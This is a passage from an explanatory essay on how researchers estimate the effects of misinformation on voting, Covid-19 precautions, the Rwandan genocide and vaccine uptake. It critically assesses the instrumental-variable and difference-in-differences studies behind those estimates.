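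The first stage was strong, with an F-statistic of 135. Each additional Italian speaker was associated with 0.538 more likes. If every like had the same effect, the average of about 464 likes per municipality would account for about 67 populist votes. The populist vote rose by an average of about 231 votes per municipality, so false stories would explain a little under 30% of the rise. That would be a substantial contribution, but it agrees with the researchers' conclusion that other factors explain most of the growth in populism.

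The instrumented estimate is close to the ordinary one, but this is weak evidence that little selection bias remained once each municipality served as its own comparison. The two estimates could not have differed much, because the number of Italian speakers explains about 90% of the variation in likes that remains after accounting for the control variables. The count of likes is therefore almost a rescaled count of Italian speakers, and anything else that changed for Italian speakers between 2013 and 2018 would push both estimates in the same direction.

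### What else Italian speakers encountered

Because the design compares changes over time, the exclusion restriction requires only that nothing except false stories made the two language groups' votes change differently between 2013 and 2018. Cantarella and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test this, but they argue that the groups are equally open to populism and that incomes, internet access and education changed in similar ways. They could not check whether votes had moved in parallel before 2013, because the Five Star Movement did not contest the 2008 election and the parties barely used Facebook then.

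There are strong reasons to doubt it, because language also determines which true stories, party posts and campaign speeches people understand. The Lega's online campaign was far bigger in 2018 than in 2013, with likes, shares and comments on posts by the party and its leader rising from about 37,000 to 14.3 million. Those posts were also in Italian, so an Italian speaker could have moved to the Lega after reading its own promises, without ever seeing a fabricated story.

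True but misleading news could also have affected the vote. An Italian news channel reviewed the 100 Italian articles with the most social media engagement before the election and found that five were hoaxes and another ten described real events out of context or left out important details. If those ten also won votes for populist parties, the instrumented estimate wrongly includes their effect in the effect of false stories.

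The choice of parties also changed differently for the two groups. Die Freiheitlichen, a radical-right German-speaking party, won 15% of the vote in South Tyrol in 2013 and did not stand in 2018. Turnout in the most German-speaking areas fell from over 80% to just over 50%. In their 2020 draft, Cantarella and colleagues checked whether supporters of German-speaking populist parties had moved to the Lega or the Five Star Movement. Support for those parties was associated with more abstention but not clearly with more votes for the two Italian parties, which they found reassuring. But abstention can also bias the result. When a Freiheitlichen voter stays at home, the populist vote in a German-speaking municipality falls, so populists seem to have gained more in Italian-speaking ones.

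Multiplying 0.538 likes by 0.145 votes per like gives a rough estimate that every 100 additional Italian speakers were associated with a relative gain of about 7.8 populist votes. If Lega posts, misleading news and the missing German-speaking party together produced half of that gain, the effect of a like would fall from 0.145 to about 0.07 votes. If they produced all of it, the effect would be zero. The Lega's national vote share rose by 13 points between the two elections, so it is quite possible that people who could easily follow its campaign and people who could not differed by 8 votes per 100.

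### Three versions of the same study

Cantarella and colleagues published their analysis three times and reached a different conclusion each time.

| Version | Ordinary estimate | Instrumented estimate | Researchers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 draft | Positive | Not distinguishable from zero | Negligible effect |
| 2020 draft | 0.371 standard deviations | 0.193 standard deviations | Less than half of the correlation is causal |
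| 2023 article | 0.124 votes per like | 0.145 votes per like | Positive effect that does not explain most populist growth |

*Results from Cantarella and colleagues. The 2020 figures give the change in the populist total, in standard deviations, when likes rise by one standard deviation.*

The first draft, *Does Fake News Affect Voting Behaviour?* (Cantarella, Fraccaroli and Volpe, 2019), reported a "negligible and non-significant effect on populist vote". Their column about it, *The effect of fake news on populist voting* (Cantarella, Fraccaroli and Volpe), was firmer and attributed exposure "entirely" to people's selection of content. That does not follow from an estimate that is merely indistinguishable from zero. They explained that populism had grown most in rural Italian-speaking areas, where exposure to false stories was relatively low.

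In that column they also suggested that social media echo chambers had probably influenced the votes of the two language groups. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusion restriction. If being in an Italian-language echo chamber changes votes even without false stories, then language affects voting in a second way, and the instrument does not isolate the effect of false stories.

The 2020 draft's abstract puts the causal part at less than half of the correlation, but 0.193 is 52% of 0.371. Given the uncertainty in both numbers, they support nothing more precise than "about half".

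Some results in the 2020 draft also depended heavily on how the researchers measured populism. When they scored parties by 23 anti-establishment words instead of exclamation marks, the instrumented effect became slightly negative. When they dropped the scores and counted votes for the Lega and the Five Star Movement, each like appeared to reduce the count by 0.45 votes. When they added votes for Die Freiheitlichen and abstentions, each like appeared to increase the count by 0.57. Estimates using three published lists of populist parties were positive, but all were smaller than the corresponding ordinary estimates.

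In their 2023 article, Cantarella and colleagues compared each municipality with itself over time, which they had not done in the 2020 draft. They also replaced recent language shares with those of 1971, set exposure in 2013 to zero instead of counting likes on the pages that already existed, and dropped abstentions and invalid votes from the main controls. Because they made these changes together, readers cannot tell from the published versions which one mattered most.

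Their view of what makes a good instrument also changed. In 2019 they used broadband growth as an alternative instrument and reported the same null result. In 2023 they argued against using broadband as an instrument because private companies decide where to build it, and those decisions probably follow local income, age and education, which also affect voting.

The 2023 article deserves the most weight, because comparing each municipality with itself and using older language shares both address real problems. But the versions imply very different amounts of selection bias, even though they share the same election, region and basic idea. Selection explained the whole correlation in the 2019 version, about half in the 2020 version, and none in the 2023 version, where the instrumented estimate was slightly larger than the ordinary one. The standard error of 0.015 covers only chance variation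 within one specification, not the much larger uncertainty about which specification is right.

### Football games as an instrument

Cheng (2023), in *Does Fake News Affect Voting Behavior?*, used college football games to study the 2016 American presidential election. He reasoned that during a big game, sports news may crowd false political stories out of local social media feeds, and people may spend less time online. People in counties near a big game when a major pro-Trump falsehood broke would then see less of it.

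Cheng identified 25 big games, which gave him 18 home counties, or 125 of 2,955 counties once he added their neighbours. He measured exposure by how often people in each media market searched Google for terms from false pro-Trump stories. Searches are an indirect sign of exposure, because people may look up a story to check it, and many see one without searching. Surveys have problems too. In earlier research by Allcott and Gentzkow, which Cheng cites, 15% of respondents remembered seeing a false story that had circulated, and 14% remembered one that the researchers had made up. An instrument can correct for random errors in measuring exposure, which would otherwise make the estimated effect too small.

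In counties in or next to a home county, searches for the false stories were 0.352 standard deviations lower than elsewhere, after Cheng controlled for the previous four presidential elections. Trump's lead over Clinton was 4.0 percentage points lower. The ratio is:

−4.0 ÷ −0.352 = 11.4 points

One standard deviation more searching would thus have raised Trump's lead by 11.4 points. If every voter the stories swayed would otherwise have chosen Clinton, his vote share would have risen by half that, 5.7 points.

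The instrument is weak, with an F between 4.4 and 6.1 depending on the specification, so Cheng also calculated Anderson–Rubin intervals. For the 11.4-point estimate, the interval runs from −1 to 33 points. Five of his six specifications give intervals that include zero, and the exception does not control for past votes. Cheng notes that five of the six intervals are centred on a positive number, but the data are still compatible with no effect, as well as with one large enough to have transformed the election.

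Exclusion is doubtful here too, because a big game displaces accurate political news as well as false stories. Cheng cites a study by Eisensee and Strömberg in which disasters that coincided with the Olympics or baseball's World Series received less American aid, so displacing true news can have real consequences. He also cites Card and Dahl's finding that unexpected football losses led to more violence by men against their wives and girlfriends. Games evidently affect people's moods, which might affect votes.

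Cheng replies that watching less television news for a day or two is unlikely to change many votes. He is probably right, but the same reasoning makes it hard to believe his own result that a day or two with fewer false stories cut Trump's lead by 4 points.

Independence and monotonicity are less of a concern, but neither is certain to hold. Counties near big games were more populous and had been slightly more Republican in earlier elections. Cheng controls for past votes and points out that any remaining Republican lean would make his estimate too low. He also accepts that a game might lead some people to spend more time on Twitter and see more false stories, but considers this harmless as long as it does not cancel out the fall in exposure among others. Meeting that condition is enough for relevance, but if the stories affected the two groups differently, the estimate could still be wrong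 for both, as in the streaming example above.

### How well the method has worked in practice

Researchers have used weather as an instrument so often that its problems are well documented. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies and counted 194 potential violations of the exclusion restriction. An earlier draft, discussed in the blog post *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), listed 137. If rain on election day lowers turnout, a researcher might use rain to estimate the effect of turnout on votes. But if another study shows that rain also affects people's mood, and mood affects how they vote, the estimate for turnout includes both effects. A successful use of rain as an instrument for one variable is therefore evidence against its use for another. According to a summary by PoliSciData, Mellon also found that plausible direct effects of weather are often large enough to overturn published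 results.

The same search is worth doing for any instrument. For football, it finds disaster coverage and domestic violence among Cheng's own references. For language in northern Italy, it would have to cover everything people read or hear in Italian.

Lal and colleagues reanalysed 70 instrumental-variable designs from 67 articles in three leading political science journals. The instrumented estimate was larger than the ordinary one in 68 designs, and at least five times as large in 24. Researchers generally use an instrument because they expect selection bias to make the ordinary estimate too large, so they would expect the instrumented estimate to be smaller.

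Some of this has innocent explanations. Correcting for measurement error makes estimates larger, and compliers may respond more strongly than other people. But among designs without random assignment, the gap between the two estimates was widest where the instrument was weakest, which is the pattern a direct effect produces when researchers divide it by a small change in exposure. Designs that used a randomised experiment as the instrument showed almost no such relationship. Lal and colleagues conclude that violated assumptions and weak instruments are probably the main cause, though they cannot say which individual studies are wrong.

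Selective publication makes the problem worse. In a typical design, the standard error of the instrumented estimate was 3.8 times that of the ordinary estimate. An estimate that imprecise has to be very large to reach statistical significance, and significant results are easier to publish. Many results were also less certain than they had seemed. The share that were not significant at the 5% level rose from 10% in the original results to between 17% and 35% with more suitable tests.

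The South Tyrol article shows neither of these warning signs. Its instrument is strong, and the instrumented estimate is only 1.2 times the ordinary one. A weak first stage is therefore unlikely to have greatly exaggerated the estimate, but Lega posts or the missing German-speaking party could still have produced part of the gain. The football study's first stage is weak, so small flaws can produce large estimates.

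Lal and colleagues recommend a placebo test, in which researchers find a group whose exposure the instrument should not have changed and check whether the instrument is still related to that group's behaviour. In Trentino–South Tyrol, they could compare Italian and German speakers who do not use social media. If the populist vote grew faster among the Italian speakers in that group too, the cause would probably be something other than false stories on Facebook. This test would need data on individual voters, but Cantarella and colleagues had only municipal totals.

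## Broadcast studies: was it the falsehood or the programme?

In South Tyrol, a person's language affected which false stories they could read, but also which party posts and news reports. Broadcasting raises a similar problem, and removing selection bias does not solve it. Suppose a lottery decided which households received a news channel, and those households then took fewer precautions against a disease than the others. We would know that the channel had changed their behaviour, but not whether its false claims had done so. The change could also have come from the channel's political slant, trust in its hosts, its cues about what people like the viewers think of the disease, or what it left out.

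Watching a channel is a bundled treatment, meaning that viewers are exposed to false claims together with other things that could produce the effect. To isolate the effect of the false claims, researchers would have to compare the channel with an otherwise identical one that made none. No such channel exists, so they look for audiences whose viewing differed as little as possible apart from the false claims.

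### Years of watching Fox News

Several Fox News hosts played down Covid-19 in early 2020. In *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News*, Simonov, Sacher and colleagues (2020) asked whether watching the channel made Americans less likely to stay at home. They used the channel's position in the local cable line-up as an instrument, because people watch more of a channel that comes early in the line-up and Fox's position was unrelated to the local traits that predicted social distancing. They used mobile phone locations to measure how many people stayed at home.

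An earlier version of *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News*, by Simonov, Sacher and colleagues, estimated that a 10% increase in Fox viewing reduced the rate of staying at home by 1.3 percentage points. The 2022 journal version put the reduction at 0.76 points. The results for CNN were inconclusive.

These estimates include the effects of years of watching Fox, as well as the effects of what it broadcast about the virus. Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Misinformation During a Pandemic* that Fox's channel numbers have changed little since its launch in 1996. People in places where Fox comes early in the line-up have therefore watched more of it for years, and Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found that this extra viewing wins votes for Republicans. By 2020 these viewers might have distrusted health officials whatever Fox told them about Covid-19. Ash and colleagues and Ananyev and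 colleagues also used channel position as an instrument to study Fox and distancing, so their estimates include the effects of past viewing too.

Simonov and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot identify the mechanism, but they offer two hints that Fox News persuaded people directly rather than by first making them Republicans. The effect was strongest in markets that had voted heavily Democratic in 2016. It was also largest in late March and April, when the White House was recommending social distancing and several Fox hosts were still attacking it. The timing makes it less likely that viewers were simply following President Trump, but it does not rule out a long-standing distrust of experts as the explanation.

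Much of what the hosts broadcast was also not false content. In March, Laura Ingraham dismissed forecasts of the epidemic as "lame panic-inducing models". That could well have discouraged people from staying at home, but it is mostly an insult rather than a claim that evidence could contradict.

### Two hosts on one network

Bursztyn and colleagues compared two programmes on Fox News, which left fewer differences besides false content that could explain viewers' behaviour. *Tucker Carlson Tonight* and *Hannity* aired back to back and were the most-watched cable news shows in the United States, with about 4 million daily viewers each. Both were conservative and broadly supported Trump.

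Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity covered the coronavirus very differently. Carlson warned in late January that it could cause a pandemic, and on 25 February he told viewers that more than a million Americans would die even if the true death rate was a quarter of current estimates. Hannity hardly mentioned the virus until the end of February. He then compared it with flu and car crashes, and on 2 March he accused Democrats of using it as a political weapon. By the middle of March, after Trump had declared a national emergency, Hannity was telling people who felt ill to stay at home, and the difference between the shows had almost disappeared.

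A comparison of these two audiences is much easier to interpret than a channel-wide estimate, because both watched the same network, probably for years, and heard a similar political message. If they behaved differently in February 2020, the general influence of Fox News is unlikely to be the reason. The difference could still come from the hosts themselves, or from anything each of them did or didn't cover.

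On 3 April 2020, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Republicans aged 55 or over, of whom 1,045 watched Fox News at least once a week. They asked these viewers when they had first changed their behaviour because of the virus, for example by washing their hands more or cancelling a trip. After adjusting for demographics and other viewing, they found that Hannity's viewers had changed about four days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's about three days earlier.

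The survey has obvious weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. People had to remember a date from weeks before, and those who did not want to believe in the danger may have preferred Hannity. Also, 69% of the regular Hannity viewers in the sample regularly watched Carlson too, so most of them had heard both accounts of the virus.

### An instrument made of viewing habits

To deal with selection, Bursztyn and colleagues built an instrument from viewing habits. Many people turn on the television at the same time each day and watch whatever their usual channel is showing. For each local media market, the researchers multiplied the share of televisions that were on when *Hannity* started by Fox's share of the audience. They excluded Fox viewers from the first number and the two shows' time slots from the second to keep people's taste for the two hosts out of the instrument.

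An invented example shows why they multiplied them. The table gives the share of households that would be watching *Hannity* if everyone stayed on their usual channel.

| | 50% of televisions on | 60% of televisions on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox has 10% of the audience | 5% | 6% | 1 point |
| Fox has 30% of the audience | 15% | 18% | 3 points |

*Invented figures.*

Having more televisions on during Hannity's slot adds 1 point to his audience where Fox is unpopular and 3 points where it is popular. Bursztyn and colleagues controlled for viewing hours and for Fox's popularity separately, so their estimate relies on the extra 2 points. A confounder would have to spread the virus particularly in places where Fox is popular and many people watch television at that hour. It would not be enough for people in Fox-watching places to be less healthy, or for people who watch television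 at that hour to go out more.

Viewing hours could still reflect how people live, so the researchers also tried versions of the instrument based on sunset. Television viewing peaks about two and a half hours after dark. On 1 February 2020, the sun set at 6:05pm in Louisville and 5:19pm in Philadelphia. *Hannity* started at 9pm in both cities, which was closer to the evening peak in Louisville. One version predicted each market's viewing from its own sunset times and habits, and another used the average habits of the surrounding region. Both gave similar results, although the regional version was a weaker instrument.

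In a later draft, *Opinions as Facts* (2022), Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues checked whether the instrument was related to county traits such as income and race, or to residents' views on issues such as climate change. They found no statistically significant relationship. But the estimates for income and for the Black and Hispanic shares of the population were too imprecise to rule out strong correlations, which matters because Covid-19 hit some of these groups especially hard.

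### The estimates

Bursztyn and colleagues estimated that raising *Hannity*'s audience relative to *Tucker Carlson Tonight*'s by one standard deviation led to about 34% more Covid-19 cases by 14 March and 24% more deaths by 28 March. These estimates barely changed in the 2022 draft.

| Outcome | Ordinary estimate, 2022 draft | Instrumented estimate, 2020 draft | Instrumented estimate, 2022 draft |
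|---|---|---|---|
| Cases by 14 March | 5% | 34% | 36% |
| Deaths by 28 March | 4% | 24% | 26% |
| Deaths by 4 April | 6% | 35% | 38% |
| Deaths by 11 April | 9% | 30% | 33% |

*Results from Bursztyn and colleagues, per standard deviation of relative viewership. The percentages are approximate because the researchers estimated effects on logarithms.*

The effects on cases faded in late March and were no longer statistically significant by early April. By 11 April, the effects on deaths were significant only at the 10% level.

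The instrumented estimates are six to seven times the ordinary ones for the first two outcomes. Lal and colleagues treated such gaps as a warning sign in their review of instrumental-variable studies. The instrument is moderately strong, with an F-statistic of about 19, so chance variation in the first stage is less of a concern than a possible direct effect of viewing habits on infections, even a small one. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest reasons for the gap that would not invalidate the estimates, such as errors in the ratings data and a stronger instrument in older counties, where more people were at risk. They also note that the ordinary estimates tend to grow as they add control variables, which suggests that selection was hiding part of the effect. This is plausible, but it assumes that unmeasured differences between counties bias the estimates in the same direction as measured ones.

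The figure for cases is also easy to misread, because few counties had recorded any cases in early March and the researchers used the logarithm of one plus the number of cases. Going from no cases to one raises this measure by 0.69, so an average rise of 0.34 could mean that half of the counties without cases recorded one each. When Bursztyn and colleagues included counties only after their first case, the estimates were smaller. The estimates for cases were no longer statistically significant, while those for deaths were significant from mid-March to early April.

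### The order of events

Bursztyn and colleagues' main evidence that coverage of the virus was responsible is the order in which the differences appeared. The gap between the two shows' coverage peaked in mid-February. The gap in their viewers' precautions peaked about two weeks later, the estimated effect on cases in mid-March, and the effect on deaths roughly two weeks after that. They argue that neither a permanent difference between places nor years of watching one host rather than the other would produce this rise and fall.

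This argument is weaker than it looks, because the gap created by a head start shrinks as the spread slows. Suppose the virus reached one county three days before another for reasons unrelated to television. While cases double every three days, the first county has twice as many as the second. Once they take twelve days to double, it has only 19% more. A gap in precautions would also fade if Hannity's viewers were simply slower to react to any new danger. It would widen while other people were changing their habits and close as everyone caught up. The order of events is consistent with an effect of the coverage, but a permanent difference could produce something similar.

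Bursztyn and colleagues also used an epidemiological model to check whether effects of this size were possible. It divides a county's adults by age and by whether the instrument shifted them towards *Hannity*. For each group j, the number of infected people I changes as follows:

change in I_j = S_j × Σ_k c(β_j, β_k) ρ_jk I_k − (γ_j + δ_j) I_j

S_j is the number of people in group j who can still catch the virus, and ρ_jk reflects how often groups j and k meet. β is higher for people who take fewer precautions, and γ and δ are the rates of recovery and death. The function c gives the risk of infection when two people meet, which Bursztyn and colleagues assume is determined by the less careful person.

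They then searched for the values of β that best reproduced their estimated deaths. On 1 March, when the groups differed most, β had to be about 27% higher among the shifted viewers than among everyone else. The difference was only about 2% when averaged over the whole county, because the instrument shifted few people. Around 95% of the additional deaths in the model were among other people, whom the viewers had infected directly or indirectly.

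A difference of 27% for a few weeks is believable, so the model shows that two television shows could plausibly have mattered this much. But it isn't independent evidence that they did, because the researchers chose its parameters to match the estimates in question.

### Gelman's objections

The statistician Andrew Gelman parodied the study in a blog post, *Information or Misinformation During a Pandemic*. He described an invented paper that used book sales as an instrument to show that following the essayist Nassim Taleb on Twitter protected people from Covid-19. He wrote, ironically, that all was well because the paper had statistically significant results and robustness checks.

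In the comments, Gelman objected more directly that places where people prefer one show differ from places where they prefer the other, and that control variables capture only some of the differences. A geographic instrument has the same problem, because it too compares places. He argued that having an "identification strategy" can lead researchers to stop looking for such differences. He also thought the likely effect was small compared with everything else that made the virus spread faster in some places than others. He compared the study to looking for differences in cancer deaths between readers of *Time* and *Life* in the 1950s instead of studying smoking.

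Gelman asked researchers to start with a simple comparison, look for its flaws and adjust for them. One reader replied that Bursztyn and colleagues had largely done this, since they had shown how counties differed and reported ordinary estimates with many combinations of controls before turning to the instrument. This is a fair defence. Their September 2020 draft reports 768 versions of each main estimate. It also includes a bootstrap and results that exclude the worst-hit states, both of which another reader had asked for. Gelman said that his post was not a serious review.

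His main objection still stands, because reanalysis cannot adjust for a difference that nobody measured. The data cover about 3,100 counties but only 204 media markets, and the early epidemic was concentrated in a few of them. In the 2022 draft, leaving out California, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Washington made the estimates slightly smaller and significant only at the 10% level.

Other studies offer mixed support. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, Ananyev and colleagues found that Fox viewing as a whole had a statistically significant effect on death rates, whereas Ash and colleagues estimated a positive effect that was not significant. In Ash and colleagues' survey, Republicans who watched Hannity began social distancing later than those who did not. The evidence that the two hosts affected when people took precautions is therefore reasonably good, but the evidence that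 they affected deaths is weaker, and I would not rely on the 24% figure.

### Silence, opinion and false statements

Even if the effect was real, it is unclear how much of it came from false content. Bursztyn and colleagues define misinformation as statements that later turned out to be false, without accusing anyone of lying or of being unreasonable given what people knew at the time. On 27 February, for example, Hannity told viewers that nobody in the United States had died from the virus. Two months later, news broke that someone had died of it on 6 February. His statement counts as misinformation under their definition, but it did not contradict the best evidence available when he made it.

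Hannity told viewers that 61,000 Americans had died of flu in 2017, implying that the new virus was less dangerous. Even if the figure was right, the comparison was misleading because the new virus had only begun to spread. His accusation that Democrats were exploiting the virus was largely opinion.

The two shows' coverage differed most when Hannity was making no claims about the virus, true or false. The researchers had five people read each script that mentioned the virus and judge whether it presented the virus as a serious threat to Americans. They automatically counted episodes that did not mention it as "no", so silence received the same score as denial. The gap peaked in mid-February, when Carlson was discussing the virus almost every night and Hannity was not discussing it at all.

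The comparison also has no neutral baseline, as Gelman joked in his post. More deaths in places that favoured Hannity could mean that Hannity made his viewers careless, or that Carlson made his unusually careful. The survey suggests some of both, since Hannity's viewers reacted later than other Fox viewers and Carlson's reacted earlier. If Carlson's warnings produced half the difference, half the estimated effect is a benefit of his show rather than a harm of Hannity's.

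In the 2022 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues stopped presenting the study as one of misinformation and described the shows as opinion programmes with "diverging narratives", a framing they kept in the journal article, *Opinions as Facts* (2023). This description fits the evidence better. They also added an experiment on why such programmes might influence people. About 1,000 regular viewers of Fox News or MSNBC had to guess a statistic, such as the unemployment rate on a past date, and could choose one clip to help them. About 75% of the Fox viewers and 60% of the MSNBC viewers chose an opinion show over a news programme, and raising the prize for a correct guess from $10 to $100 made no clear difference. Viewers seem to treat these hosts as sources of fact, so the same claim might have less effect if it came from someone else.

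### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

David Yanagizawa-Drott, who co-wrote the Hannity study, had earlier estimated the effect of RTLM, a radio station that encouraged the killing of Rwanda's Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), he compared villages with better and worse reception, which varied partly because hills blocked the signal. He accounted for factors such as distance from the transmitters, and used later prosecutions to measure how many people had taken part. He attributed roughly 10% of the violence to the station, or about 51,000 perpetrators, including some in neighbouring villages.

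The estimate depends on the assumption that the hills affected the killing only by blocking the radio signal. Hills can also make a village harder for militias to reach, so it matters that he compared villages whose own terrain was similar.

In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), Scott Straus had already rejected the common view that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide. He examined the broadcasts' reach, timing and content, interviewed perpetrators, and concluded that radio mattered only in combination with the wider violence. Yanagizawa-Drott's result is partly consistent with this, because an effect of 10% leaves 90% of the violence to other causes. In 2018, Gordon Danning questioned whether researchers can infer a station's influence from where its signal was available, since people who can receive a broadcast may not listen to it. If few villagers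 listened, each listener would have to account for many more perpetrators, which is possible only if listeners passed the message on or led others.

Even if the 10% figure is right, it estimates the effect of incitement, only part of which is false content. RTLM portrayed Tutsi civilians as accomplices of a rebel army, which was false of the great majority. It also urged listeners to kill, and an order is neither true nor false. Some broadcasts named people and described where to find them, which was more dangerous when the information was accurate. Listeners could also gather, correctly, that the authorities would not punish them. The false claims may have made people more willing to follow the orders, but we cannot tell how much from differences in reception, because villages that could hear the false claims could also hear everything else.

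## Sudden events: health scares, court rulings and official statements

Villages with good and bad radio reception may always have differed in other ways, and so may counties with different television habits. Such lasting differences matter less when a false claim becomes public on a known date and official records show what people did before and after. Vaccination registers and hospital records work well for this because they don't rely on memory and usually cover large populations.

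### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose a regional television station broadcasts a false report about a vaccine. People in the neighbouring region watch a different station and never hear about it.

| | Before the report | After the report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the report | 92% | 84% | −8 points |
| Neighbouring region | 88% | 85% | −3 points |
| Difference between regions | 4 points | −1 point | −5 points |

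*Invented figures for vaccine uptake.*

Someone who looked only at the first region would blame the report for all 8 points. But uptake also fell by 3 points where nobody saw it, so the difference-in-differences estimate is:

(84 − 92) − (85 − 88) = −5 points

The two regions can start at different levels, because any lasting difference between them cancels out. What the method requires is parallel trends: without the report, uptake in the first region would also have fallen by 3 points. If Y(0) is uptake without the report, then:

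E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | exposed] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | unexposed]

Nobody can observe the left-hand side, since the first region did get the report. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs of trouble:

- **Earlier trends:** uptake in the two regions should have moved together in the years before the report.
- **Placebo dates:** if researchers pretend that the report went out two years earlier, they should find no effect.
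- **Unaffected outcomes:** the report should not have changed things unrelated to it, such as attendance at eye tests.

A study can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. If a large vaccination clinic in the first region happened to close in the month of the broadcast, earlier trends and placebo dates would show no problem. The checks can also miss a slow drift. If the first region was losing an extra point a year for some other reason, a few years of noisy figures might not reveal it, but after five years it would account for the whole estimate.

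### The MMR scare in the United Kingdom

In February 1998, *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about twelve children with developmental disorders and bowel symptoms. The parents of eight blamed the MMR vaccine. The paper did not claim to have proved a link, but Wakefield told reporters that children should have three separate vaccines until further research could rule out a link. *Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth, 2008) lists 13 main studies that later rejected a causal link. *The Lancet* later retracted the paper by Wakefield and colleagues.

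MMR uptake in England fell by about 11 percentage points between 1997 and 2003, then rose by about 4 by 2005. The whole country heard the claim, so Anderberg and colleagues had no unexposed region to use as a comparison. They compared 95 health authority areas with different shares of adults who had stayed in education until at least 19, and estimated that uptake fell by about 10 points more among highly educated parents than among others. Before the scare, highly educated parents had been about 7 points more likely to accept the vaccine. At its height they were 1 to 3 points less likely, and by 2005 uptake was 84% in both groups.

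The ten points measure how much more one group reacted than the other, not the scare's total effect, since less educated parents had heard the claim too. The figure also depends on extrapolation, because no area consisted entirely of highly educated parents. Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth (2011) describe the result more cautiously in the published version, *Anatomy of a health scare*, as a faster decline in areas with more educated parents. A survey of individual children born in 2000 and 2001 supports their reading. Uptake was about 2.5 points lower among children of highly educated mothers, after adjusting for income and other traits.

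The area data began in 1997, so Anderberg and colleagues had almost no earlier trend to check and looked at other outcomes instead. Attendance for cervical smear tests rose among educated women, which is evidence against a general retreat from preventive medicine. But uptake of the other childhood vaccines, which nobody had linked to autism, also fell by about 6 or 7 points more among educated parents.

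Anderberg and colleagues think this happened because the scare made parents wary of other vaccines. They point out that the decline occurred in the same group, and only among children due their early vaccines after the scare began. But the decline would look much the same if educated parents had been losing trust in vaccines for some other reason. In that case, the decline in other vaccines shows how much MMR uptake would have fallen anyway, and the extra reaction to the scare shrinks from ten points to three or four.

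Refusing MMR also did not always leave a child unprotected. In the survey, 5.3% of children had received a separate measles vaccine, which parents had to buy privately. All three single vaccines together cost well over £200. Richer families were more likely to turn down MMR, but no more likely to turn down other vaccines.

### The Rimini court ruling

In March 2012, a court in the Italian city of Rimini awarded compensation to a family after accepting that the MMR vaccine had caused their child's autism. News reports that the court had ruled this way were accurate, but the claim it accepted was false. Google searches in Italy for "vaccines autism" rose by 600%.

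*Vaccine hesitancy and (fake) news* (Carrieri, Madio and Principe, 2019) compared vaccination in 21 Italian regions and provinces from 2006 to 2016. It used broadband coverage to measure how easily people could find the false claims that spread online after the ruling. After 2012, each additional 10 points of coverage was associated with 1.44 points lower MMR uptake. These are regional averages, so they don't identify which parents were responsible. The study also estimates one average effect for the whole period after the ruling, so it does not establish whether uptake recovered.

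Carrieri and colleagues argue that old telephone lines and difficult terrain, rather than local demand, determined where broadband spread. Cantarella and colleagues doubted this, so they later rejected broadband as an instrument.

The estimate held up when Carrieri and colleagues removed the controls for income and education, and grew to 1.93 points when they gave each region its own straight-line trend. They also ran 2,000 placebo analyses with randomly chosen years and levels of coverage. The placebo estimates averaged zero, and the real estimate was far outside their usual range. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the placebo analyses provide little evidence about parallel trends, because shuffling the data removes any pattern that another cause produced.

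The treatment of time is a bigger weakness. Broadband coverage rose from 15% to 76% over the period, but Carrieri and colleagues adjusted for a single national trend instead of for each year separately, because they had only about 215 observations. If vaccination began to fall faster everywhere after 2012 for reasons unrelated to broadband, the later years would combine low uptake with high coverage, and the estimated effect of broadband would include part of the national fall.

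As in England, the pattern extended to other vaccines. Ten more points of coverage was associated with polio vaccination 1.23 points lower and hepatitis B vaccination 1.55 points lower. These differences were almost the same as for MMR, although the court had ruled only on MMR. The ruling may have damaged trust in all vaccines, or something else may have lowered uptake of all of them in the same places.

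### The HPV vaccine in Denmark

In 2009, Denmark began offering girls a free vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. On 26 March 2015, the channel TV2 broadcast the documentary "The Vaccinated Girls – Sick and Abandoned", in which girls blamed the vaccine for their illnesses. About 466,000 people, nearly 10% of Danes aged 12 or over, watched it.

Hansen and Schmidtblaicher (2019), in *A Dynamic Model of Vaccine Compliance*, estimated what happened next from weekly vaccination records. For girls born in a given year, their model predicts:

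expected first doses in a week = δ × share who normally start at that age × number of girls

Here δ is compliance, the share of girls who would eventually start the course if conditions stayed the same. The model raises δ for the following week when more girls turn up than it predicted, and lowers it when fewer do. After the documentary, compliance fell from about 95% to just over 30%.

This is a time-series study rather than a difference-in-differences design, and Hansen and Schmidtblaicher say it cannot establish causality. They call the timing a "smoking gun" because nobody has a good alternative explanation. They also note that HPV vaccination changed little in Norway and Sweden, which makes a cause common to all three countries unlikely.

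Reports of side effects in Denmark surged after the documentary, from 15 suspected cases in February 2015 to 53 in March and 150 in May. Over the whole year there were 153 reports per 10,000 doses in Denmark, compared with 12 in Norway. These reports do not fit a faulty batch of vaccine, which might have explained a sudden fall in vaccination in Denmark alone. The documentary and the coverage that followed probably led people to blame the vaccine for symptoms they would otherwise have explained differently.

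Hansen and Schmidtblaicher also found that more news articles about side effects predicted lower compliance in the following weeks. This is weaker evidence because some of the articles reported that vaccinations were already falling. Most of the articles were also accurate, though potentially misleading, reports that people suspected side effects. One of the few false claims was a newspaper headline saying that one in 500 girls became seriously ill from the vaccine.

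*The contagious nature of a vaccine scare* (Gørtz, Brewer and colleagues, 2020) used boys as a proper comparison group for a related question. Danish girls usually received the HPV vaccine at the same appointment as their second MMR dose. Boys were due the same MMR dose, but the programme did not offer them the HPV vaccine.

| Had a second MMR dose by age 13 | Born 1996–2000 | Born 2001–2003 | Change |
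|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 87.5% | 79.8% | −7.7 points |
| Boys | 82.9% | 78.5% | −4.4 points |
| Difference | 4.6 points | 1.3 points | −3.3 points |

*Results from Gørtz and colleagues. The changes are calculated from their averages.*

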